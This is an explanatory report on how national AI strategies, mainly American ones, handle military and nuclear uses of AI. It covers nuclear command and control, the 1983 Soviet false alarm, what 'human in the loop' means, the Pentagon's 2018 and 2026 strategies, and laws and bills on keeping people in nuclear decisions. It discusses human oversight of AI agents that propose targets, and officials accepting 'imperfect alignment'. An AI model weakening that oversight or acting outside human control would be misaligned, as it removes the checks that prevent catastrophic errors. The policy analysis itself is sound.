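# How national AI strategies treat military and nuclear uses of AI

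## What an AI strategy is, and what counts as a nuclear use of AI

A national AI strategy is a government's official plan for developing and using artificial intelligence across the country. The major states have published such plans since 2016, and these deal mostly with research funding, computing power, skills, industry and regulation. Some also cover the armed forces, and defence ministries often write a separate military plan. Much of what governments have promised about AI and nuclear weapons appears outside both kinds of plan, in nuclear policy reviews, laws, testimony to legislatures and diplomatic texts.

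Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5). India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan hold theirs outside the treaty. A survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) found that all nine have shown an interest in bringing advanced AI into their armed forces.

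### The kinds of official document

The six kinds of text relevant here differ in who writes them, who they are written for, and how easily a government can go back on them.

| Document | Who writes it | Main readers | How far it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI strategy | The head of government's office, or a science or economics ministry | Companies, researchers, other departments | Sets a direction; budgets and laws have to give it effect |
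| Defence AI strategy | The defence ministry | The armed forces, arms makers, allies | Guides the ministry's own staff until the ministry revises it |
| Nuclear posture review | In the United States, the executive branch | Adversaries, allies, Congress, the nuclear forces | States policy for as long as the leadership keeps to it |
| Statute | The legislature | The government and the courts | Has the force of domestic law, but may contain no more than a statement of policy |
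| White paper | The government or one ministry | The public, the legislature, foreign governments | Explains official policy; has no legal force of its own |
| Diplomatic statement | Leaders or foreign ministries, alone or jointly | Other governments | A political commitment, unless the states conclude a treaty |

A document's title is not a reliable sign of how binding it is. In the 2022 US nuclear posture review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. A later administration can drop that promise by writing another review. How firmly a statute binds the executive depends largely on the verb. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress wrote that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", which leaves the executive more room than "shall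 not" would. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), which briefs members of Congress on nuclear command, classes this passage as a policy statement.

Diplomatic statements range from a short account of one meeting between two presidents to a declaration endorsed by dozens of states. None has yet created a legal duty on this subject. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, find no legal framework that requires nuclear-armed states to keep a human in the loop.

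### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that warn of attack, support decisions and carry nuclear orders. The American system has more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, command posts, aircraft, telephone lines and undersea cables. It is the worked example here because it is the best documented.

The chain starts with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars then track the missile along its path. Because a single instrument can be wrong, the warning system uses two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Officers use the combined data to assess whether an attack on North America or US allies is under way.

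If they think it may be, the President joins an emergency call with the defence secretary, the country's most senior military officer and other commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options. They can only advise the President. The Congressional Research Service, in a separate account of launch authority, stresses that the President needs nobody's agreement and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. The President can choose a prepared plan from the satchel that a military aide keeps close by, ask for a different plan if there is time, or wait.

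To order a nuclear launch, the President proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, then sends the order to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for the nuclear forces. Coded messages go to the crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers, who carry out the launch.

A long-range missile from Russian territory takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. Some analysts estimate that, after warning, consultation and the mechanics of launch are accounted for, the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. However, Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy also lets a president ride out an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive, rather than launch within those minutes.

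AI is attractive in the early part of the chain mainly because time is short. Software that sorts sensor data faster could give a leader more minutes to think, but it could also deliver a false warning sooner and make it seem more authoritative. The Pentagon's "always/never" requirement for NC3 combines two competing demands: a genuine presidential order must always get through, and a launch without one must never happen.

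### The false alarm of September 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites raised an alarm that five missiles had been launched from US territory. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as such. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, he did so because he expected an American first strike to involve far more missiles, he did not fully trust the satellite system, and the ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds.

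The popular account overstates Petrov's role when it says he prevented a nuclear war single-handed. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), a specialist research site, notes that at least three layers of assessment stood above the satellite command centre, with the General Staff at the top. Soviet launch procedure also differed from the American one. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the Soviet procedure from memoirs, interviews and the few surviving documents. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. After a validated alarm, the political and military leaders could issue a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order without giving one. They would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and even then they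 could have chosen not to respond.

Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. The Arms Control Association says he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig says Petrov reported his assessment to the higher command centre, which fits better with a system that automatically sent serious alarms up the chain of command.

Even the smaller story is a good argument for the human step. The satellites' designers were particularly proud that computers, not people, assessed the signals, but the algorithm got it wrong. Petrov corrected it using information the computer lacked about how a nuclear war would probably begin and how unreliable a new warning system could be. Nobody knows what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. His judgment came at the warning stage, several steps before any leader would have had to decide whether to launch.

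### In, on and out of the loop

A human is *in* the loop when a defined step in the process cannot happen without that person's action. A human is *on* the loop when the machine carries out the step by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of* the loop when the machine completes the step and nobody can intervene.

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe single steps, so one system can contain all three arrangements. In 1983 a computer classified the satellite signal with no person involved. The alarm could travel upward automatically while the duty officer contested it, which is close to a human on the loop. A launch still needed an order from people. A claim that a nuclear system "has a human in the loop" therefore means little until someone names the step. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear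 Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also reports that each country has its own understanding of "human control", which may mean in the loop, on the loop or something else.

### Eight nuclear uses of AI

"AI" covers two different technologies. Rule-based software follows instructions its developers wrote, and its behaviour is fairly predictable. The United States and the Soviet Union built it into nuclear command during the Cold War, and warning systems still rely on it to identify launches. Machine learning derives statistical patterns from data, which makes it more flexible but also makes its errors harder to trace. The following list covers both.

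1. Running and guarding nuclear power plants. Software that spots the early signs of a failing coolant pump would be a simple case.

2. Misuse by others to make nuclear or radiological weapons. In an October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, the Biden administration called for rapid testing of AI models' capacity to "generate or exacerbate nuclear and radiological risks". The concern is what somebody else might do with a model.

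3. Designing, making and maintaining warheads. A weapons laboratory might, for instance, train a model to predict how the materials in an ageing warhead will deteriorate.

4. Early warning and intelligence. India plans a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites, according to SIPRI. Better surveillance of this kind can help to find missile silos, aircraft and mobile launchers.

5. Planning and decision support, in which software sorts information or proposes options and a person then decides. China reportedly uses Ernie Bot, a large language model from the company Baidu, to improve combat simulations and support military decisions. Nobody has shown that it does so for nuclear planning.

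6. Authorising and executing a launch. The nearest historical case is Perimeter, a Soviet system of command rockets that could send launch orders directly to missile silos if the normal chain broke down. In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed a mode, often called the Dead Hand, in which a reserve command post would issue the order automatically after it had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The documents Podvig cites show that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way.

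7. Guiding delivery vehicles. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed.

8. Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces. In 2024 and 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, used AI-guided drones that damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers, as Su and colleagues record.

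The list includes power plants, misuse and warhead work partly so that readers don't assume every nuclear reference in an AI strategy is about the command of the government's own arsenal. A strategy can mention nuclear matters repeatedly and refer only to reactors or terrorism.

Conventional and nuclear uses of AI can overlap because some military systems serve both purposes. Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. AI that a ministry buys for conventional war can therefore affect nuclear decisions. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

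New AI is likelier to arrive in early warning and decision support than in machines that launch missiles by themselves, although the latter get most of the public attention. Dumbacher, who worked on the US–Chinese commitment on human control while in government, writes that most upgrades in the US nuclear modernisation replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add machine learning. The exceptions are probably planning systems, the integration of intelligence data and early warning. In all of these, a person would still decide, using information that software had helped to produce. Over time, that person may start to mistake the machine's suggestions for their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. There have also been very few nuclear crises from which a model could learn, so its suggestions might be least reliable in a crisis, when they matter most.

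### The matters in dispute

This leads to three disagreements, one of which is over what joint texts commit states to. In November 2024, as Cortino and Murphy record, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that any decision to use nuclear weapons should stay under human control. This is a real agreement between two nuclear rivals, but it is one sentence long and has no means of verification.

It can also be unclear what a pledge covers, because the decision to use nuclear weapons is one step in a chain. The US, British and French formula covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which may or may not include those of a duty officer in Petrov's position.

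A government that leaves nuclear weapons out of its AI strategy may have no plans for AI in this area, may be keeping its plans secret, or may regard nuclear command as another ministry's responsibility. The strategy alone will rarely show which. In June 2025, SIPRI counted just over half of the nuclear-armed states as having explicitly said they intend to keep human control over decisions on nuclear use. As of that October, according to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons.

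## The United States: from a cautious military AI strategy to an "AI-first" force

The first American AI strategy was the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which the Obama administration published in October 2016. It listed priorities for federal research money, including basic science, safety, ethics, shared data sets and training. A companion report recommended a single government policy on autonomous weapons, consistent with the law of war, but neither document set out a plan for the armed forces to adopt AI.

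Patrick Shanahan, then deputy defence secretary, approved the Pentagon's classified AI strategy in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). The Department of Defense released a 17-page public summary on 12 February 2019, the day after President Trump signed an executive order on AI for the whole country. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) pointed out that the order did not name China, while the Pentagon's summary described Chinese and Russian spending on military AI as a threat to American military advantages and to the international order.

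### Speed and safety in the 2018 strategy

The 2018 strategy looks cautious mainly in comparison with its successor. Its opening sentence tells the department to "accelerate the adoption of AI", and it calls for a culture of "failing quickly, early, and on a small scale". But the uses it describes are fairly modest. Software would identify objects in images, warn crews of hidden dangers, suggest courses of action to commanders and reduce paperwork. Engineers were already working on prototypes to predict which parts of an F-16 or a Bradley fighting vehicle would fail.

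*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI survey (Saalman, 2026), describes the 2018 strategy as promoting centralised infrastructure. The department called this a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, technical standards and cloud services. It was meant to let units far from headquarters run their own experiments. A new office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was responsible for building this foundation and turning successful prototypes into working systems.

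Ethics and safety were one of the strategy's five main lines of effort. The department promised to write ethical principles, fund research into AI that has fewer accidents and can explain its outputs, and look for ways AI could reduce civilian casualties. It also promised an open dialogue with other countries on AI safety "to reduce the chance of misperception, miscalculation, or accidents". The strategy cited Directive 3000.09 as an example of existing rules. This Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

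Some readers doubted that the department could be both fast and ethical. Bryson Bort, the head of a cybersecurity company, told the National Security Institute at George Mason University (NSI 2019) that there would be a "diametric tension" once the Pentagon tried to carry out the strategy. He cited the Google employees who had refused to support Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project.

### From principles to adoption, 2020–2025

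In February 2020, the Department of Defense adopted ethical principles that commit it to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can switch off a deployed system if it starts to behave in ways they did not intend.

In November 2023 the Pentagon under Biden replaced the 2018 text with the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*. The new strategy described a pyramid with good data at the base, analysis in the middle and responsible AI at the top, on the reasoning that commanders could not have trustworthy AI until the department had put its data in order. It listed better awareness of the battlefield and faster "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, among the gains for the armed forces. Speed was therefore an official goal before the second Trump administration. Defense One's *Grok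 is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), which is otherwise hostile to the 2026 strategy, acknowledges that the Biden-era text also emphasised rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, the most capable ones on the market.

*America's AI Action Plan*, the national AI strategy that the Trump administration published in July 2025, has a chapter on defence that urges the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively while keeping it secure and reliable. Its proposals include a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, more automation of routine work, and better AI teaching at military colleges. The Pentagon would also make agreements with cloud companies to get priority access to computing power in a national emergency.

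None of those proposals concerns nuclear forces. Elsewhere, the plan presents nuclear weapons as a danger from other people, and Saalman quotes its warning that AI may pose "novel national security risks" in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The plan also treats nuclear fission and fusion as fields in which the United States should compete. Saalman doubts that an administration with these priorities would accept many limits on AI.

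### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memorandum to the Pentagon's leaders, the heads of its agencies and the military's senior commanders. The Department of War (2026) published it three days later. (The Trump administration uses this name for the Defense Department, although a formal change of name would need an act of Congress.)

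Hegseth's stated aim is "America's Military AI Dominance", which he plans to achieve by turning the department into an "AI-first" fighting force. He wants units to redesign tasks as if today's AI had existed when those tasks were first designed, rather than just add AI to the way people already work. He relies heavily on private companies and counts their investment in computing and models as a core American advantage, along with two decades of data from military and intelligence operations.

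Hegseth issued two other memoranda on the same day, one on innovation and one on data, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. The data memorandum restructures Advana, the department's main analytics system, around a new "War Data Platform". AFACPO's *January 9 memoranda set new direction for innovation data and artificial intelligence* (2026) says the purpose is to give staff standard, secure access to data they can trust.

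### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" carry most of the strategy's practical content.

| Project | Area | What it is to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | New ways of fighting with AI and against it, which elite units and technology companies find and test in competition |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
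| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations, with faster feedback between their developers and their users |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | A quicker route from technical intelligence to new weapons, in "hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | A new approach to deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Leading commercial AI models for three million military and civilian staff |
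| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | A method for building AI agents and using them in office work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports every month to the deputy secretary and the head of research and engineering. Hegseth gave each project six months to reach a first demonstration, which the system's future users carry out. He also told every military department, combatant command and agency to pick at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which had by then absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, ranks these projects by speed and impact.

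The department launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025, before Hegseth signed, and more than 1.3 million staff have used it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. A Pentagon official told the newspaper that one Army corps used it to write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, which usually takes nine to twelve months. The time saving is large, but this is an anecdote from the organisation that runs the programme, with no information about the quality of the orders.

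Hegseth announced in January that Pentagon networks would carry Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the department's portal on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In September, the department was preparing to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

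Agent Network matters more for questions of human control. An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. The department launched the network on 25 June 2026 with the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes how the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into a structured set of options for a commander. These options, which include targets, should arrive within seconds.

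This is decision support, since a person still chooses. However, software that finds the targets and frames the options has already made many of the selections behind the commander's choice.

### Data, speed and the terms for suppliers

An office that holds data normally decides who may see it, but the memorandum lets the CDAO order the release of any of the department's data to a cleared user with a valid purpose, subject to security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify its refusal to the head of research and engineering, who can overturn it or take it to the deputy secretary. Hegseth also gave every part of the department 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data.

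Under other rules, the armed forces should have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and the department will treat a company's ability to meet that deadline as a primary criterion when buying them. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. The department will also review the funding of military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI.

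Suppliers must also build systems with open interfaces, so that another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. Their models must meet benchmarks for "objectivity", and Hegseth bans models that he considers tuned to put diversity policy or other "social ideology" ahead of truthful answers. In October 2026 the department sent its buyers sample contract language on ideological neutrality, but *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) traces that guidance to a 2025 executive order, not to Hegseth's strategy.

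The most important condition concerns usage policies, which AI companies use to forbid certain uses of their products. Hegseth wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Defense One concludes that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard for force in general, and no longer a higher standard of "meaningful human control". But the American standard for autonomous weapons is "human judgment", and US officials have deliberately avoided the phrase "human control" for conventional weapons, as Saalman explains. The contract clause also leaves the Pentagon's own rules for its commanders in place, since it restricts only what the supplier can forbid, and Hegseth did not repeal Directive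 3000.09. The clause does remove an outside check, because a company that objected to a particular lawful use could no longer rely on its terms of service to prevent it.

### What happened to safety and ethics

The 2018 summary had a chapter on ethics and safety, but the 2026 strategy uses neither word. "Responsible AI" appears once, in quotation marks, in a heading that continues "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The text under that heading deals with ideology and usage policies. The word "human" also appears only once, in a quotation from an executive order about "human flourishing". The strategy does not mention civilian casualties, explainable AI or the five principles of 2020.

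The department's attitude to testing has clearly changed. In 2018 it promised to "pioneer approaches for AI test, evaluation, verification, and validation". In 2026 Hegseth wrote that staff must eliminate "blockers to data sharing", and in the same sentence listed security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. He may have meant that testing itself is a blocker, or that staff should remove whatever holds testing up, but either way he treats testing as a source of delay.

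Hegseth is blunter about risk in general, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was telling the armed forces to accept some AI that does not reliably do what its users want. But he did not define the term, and he could have meant agreement among offices, in which case he was making an ordinary complaint about bureaucracy.

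The contrast is partly due to the documents being of different kinds. The 2018 text was a public summary, written partly to win over technology companies and allies. The 2026 text is a set of orders to staff, who already had the 2020 principles. But Hegseth told the CDAO to bring all existing guidance on AI into line with his memorandum, so older rules that slow adoption are open to revision even where he did not mention them.

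### The case for speed and the objections

Hegseth argues for acceleration because commercial AI models improve so quickly that an army which takes years to approve one will fight with an obsolete tool. He expects military AI to be a race "for the foreseeable future", won by the side that learns fastest, and he thinks small competing teams learn faster than central planners. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*.

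Some in industry go further. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, believes the West has "lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of military AI. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and intelligence, so it has a commercial interest in faster military purchasing.

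This argument is more convincing for office work, where mistakes usually do little harm and someone has time to notice them, than for targeting, where a mistake can kill people before anyone corrects it. Hegseth's memorandum applies the same rule on speed to both.

Defense One mainly objects that the strategy drops ethics just when officers most need guidance. Hegseth neither repeats nor rescinds the older standards, so commanders could interpret them differently or ignore them. The Brennan Center warns that military AI in general can reduce people to "blips and data points on a screen" and so make soldiers less sensitive to killing. Reporting on the launch of Agent Network, Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, described continuing concern about the power and governance of software agents.

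The department publicly describes the agents as "human-supervised", according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. The term could mean that an officer approves every target ("in the loop") or only monitors the agents and can intervene ("on the loop").

Congress has shown more interest in oversight than Hegseth did. In their versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the armed services committees of both chambers told the department to adopt commercial AI, but also to develop governance frameworks and set up teams to oversee and assess its models. INSS's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, from the Pentagon's National Defense University, treats these provisions and Hegseth's strategy as part of one effort to make AI central to national power.

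### Later orders in 2026

Since January, names and organisation have changed more than the strategy itself. In September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. As a result, the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, with a mission to enable an "SI-First" military, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office's programmes continue as before, and the new term does not mean that the Pentagon has reached a technical milestone.

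Less is now public about how the office works. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that its redesigned website named only two officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail".

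On 30 September, Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

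### "Nuclear" and "deterrence" in the two strategies

The 2026 strategy does not contain the word "nuclear", and it uses "deterrence" only once, in the description of Project Grant. The project is to enable the "transformation of deterrence from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum gives no other details of the project, and the Department of War's press release and the project list on its AI website only repeat that sentence.

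The sentence is vague and can be read in several ways. "Posture" often means where a country keeps its troops and ships, and Defense One interprets the project as an effort to plan this more dynamically. "Interpretable results" might refer to software that estimates how an opponent has reacted to an exercise or a deployment. Project Grant could also involve nuclear weapons, since deterrence is their main stated purpose in the US, but the published description contains no evidence that it does.

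Hegseth did not exempt the nuclear forces, either. His memorandum ordered the commanders of all the combatant commands, including Strategic Command, to choose three AI projects each and appoint an official to integrate AI. Its rules on data, model updates and waivers make no exception for NC3. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, but that limit does not cover the promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop, which is policy, not law. However, nothing in the memorandum suggests that Hegseth had that promise in mind, and Strategic Command was not among the three commands that helped to launch Agent Network.

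Saalman, citing a Pentagon fact sheet, writes that the 2018 strategy "omits nuclear integration". The full summary of the strategy never uses the word "nuclear", and it mentions "deterrence" only in a general sentence about the department's mission. Although the U.S. approach turned from caution to speed, neither published strategy discusses nuclear weapons. However, the complete 2018 strategy is classified, and Hegseth's memorandum refers to a classified annex with its own special initiatives, so either could deal with nuclear forces.

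## The United States: nuclear policy on AI outside the AI strategies

American officials have written a lot about AI and nuclear weapons, but not in the military's published AI strategies. Their promises about who controls a nuclear launch appear in a commission's report, a nuclear posture review, a presidential framework and an annual defence law. Their plans for using AI in nuclear work come mainly from the Energy Department, which designs and builds warheads, and from Strategic Command.

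### The promise of a human in the loop

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on AI and defence, published its final report. As Saalman records, the report recommended that the United States "clearly and publicly affirm existing U.S. policy" that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also recommended seeking the same commitment from Russia and China. The commissioners wanted to ensure that no war would start because a machine had authorised a launch.

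The Biden administration made its public statement in October 2022, in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the President's decision, which includes at least some of the work before and after the order. The promise went further than the commission's recommendation, which dealt only with authorisation.

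The sentence about keeping a human in the loop does not mention AI. It gives the last safeguard in a paragraph about accidental and unauthorised launches, in a passage on escalation risks. The department first explains that American land-based missiles are on day-today alert, not "hair trigger" alert, under several layers of control. It expects redundant sensors to leave the President enough time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios, and adds that the United States does not rely on launching while under attack.

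The promise is about people rather than a technology, so it applies to the rule-based software of the Cold War as much as to a modern language model. But the department named no official to enforce it and did not list the actions it considered critical.

The wording is also unusual for the Pentagon, which avoids the word "loop" in its rules on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official who helped draft the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, argues that the word falsely implies continuous supervision of a weapon from launch to impact. His objection is reasonable for guided missiles, which usually have nobody steering them in flight, but it applies less to the nuclear promise, which concerns decisions made before launch.

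### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

In October 2024 Biden issued the first US national security memorandum on AI. Its main nuclear provisions concerned the misuse of AI by others, but a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, barred all agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing the human in the loop from the nuclear actions described in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

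The framework's wording was almost the same as in 2022, but it instructed officials who were buying and using AI, and it turned a general promise to keep people involved into a specific prohibition.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". Biden's officials had issued the framework under the 2024 memorandum, so the prohibition was almost certainly rescinded too.

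The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. In it, Trump requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition is closer to having a human supervise the system ("on the loop") than to having a human approve each action ("in the loop"). The phrase "human oversight" appears once, where Trump criticizes America's competitors for having little regard for it.

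Trump also promises to safeguard "the constitutional chain of command", which he defines as a succession of individuals. This arguably keeps a machine from holding any authority over nuclear forces. It does not determine whether a person must check the satellite data or the list of options that reaches the President, because a chain of command covers only who gives orders to whom.

Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, a policy on AI governance for national security systems, and an update of Directive 3000.09, all due within 90 days, by early September. The annex could contain a nuclear prohibition at least as strict as Biden's, but it could not reassure foreign governments because they would not see it.

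Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, counts the memorandum as one of two June directives that moved the administration towards a more cautious stance on AI. The privacy group EPIC takes the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). For nuclear command, EPIC's description is closer to what happened, because Trump cancelled a written prohibition and put no equivalent in the public text.

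### What Congress has enacted and proposed

In 2023, members of both parties tried to write the human role into law by introducing the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, in the House in April and in the Senate in May. It would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that was not under "meaningful human control". This would have been a stronger limit than a statement of policy, because officials cannot lawfully spend money for a purpose that Congress has prohibited. But the bill depended on the phrase "meaningful human control", which American experts still disagree about how to define, and neither version became law.

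In December 2024, Congress passed a milder provision on AI, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. The first of its two parts is a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force, and is fairly favourable to AI. Lawmakers saw opportunities to use AI to protect strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient, and model how ageing weapons would function. They also asked for "particular care" so that AI would not make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

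The second part is a mildly worded statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise nuclear safeguards in three areas: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The reference to messages goes beyond the 2022 promise. A crew that receives a launch order has to know it is genuine, and AI could help an attacker forge one.

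But Congress committed to a narrower human role than the Pentagon had. Section 1638 covers carrying out the President's decision but not informing it. The principle of positive human action would technically be met even if software gave the President a false picture of an attack and officers then carried out the resulting order by hand.

The campaign group Encode, which says it helped to develop the provision, describes it in stronger terms. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* calls the provision the first American policy on AI in nuclear command and claims that it "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. The provision was at most the first such policy in statute, since the 2022 review and the 2024 framework came earlier.

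The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, seems to have added nothing on this point. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a subtitle on AI in the act's part on cyberspace, and the nuclear provisions are elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* describes a permanent minimum of 400 deployed land-based missiles, an earlier date for a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, and a programme to develop new or modified warheads within five years. It mentions no clause on AI, although an overview could miss a minor one.

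Interest revived in 2026, partly because of Hegseth's January strategy. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) also points to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that February and March. Anthropic had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures.

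Several senators then proposed limits. Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill in March, which Congress Docket summarises in *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The U.S. Senate's *SAM AI Bill* (2026), which Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, classes any use of AI in NC3 as a "high-consequence" application, along with uses such as cyber operations and intelligence for lethal targeting. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal year 2027, which included a nuclear ban. Most of the draft's language on AI came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

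The proposals differ mainly in which step they would reserve for people.

| Text | Nuclear provision | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Block Nuclear Launch bills, April and May 2023 | No federal money for a launch by an autonomous system outside "meaningful human control" | Never enacted |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including human action in carrying out the President's decision | In force as a statement of policy |
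| Slotkin's bill, March 2026 | The Defense Department may not use AI to execute a nuclear launch or detonation | Not enacted |
| Gillibrand's bill, June 2026 | No AI in the targeting of nuclear weapons | Not enacted |
| Senate committee's draft act, June 2026 | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Not enacted |

Slotkin would bar machines from carrying out a launch, and the committee would bar them from deciding to launch. Neither limit clearly covers software that recommends what to strike if a person makes the final choice. Gillibrand's ban on targeting would extend to planning, but the committee left it out. The committee otherwise mostly supported the Pentagon's expanding use of generative AI and agents.

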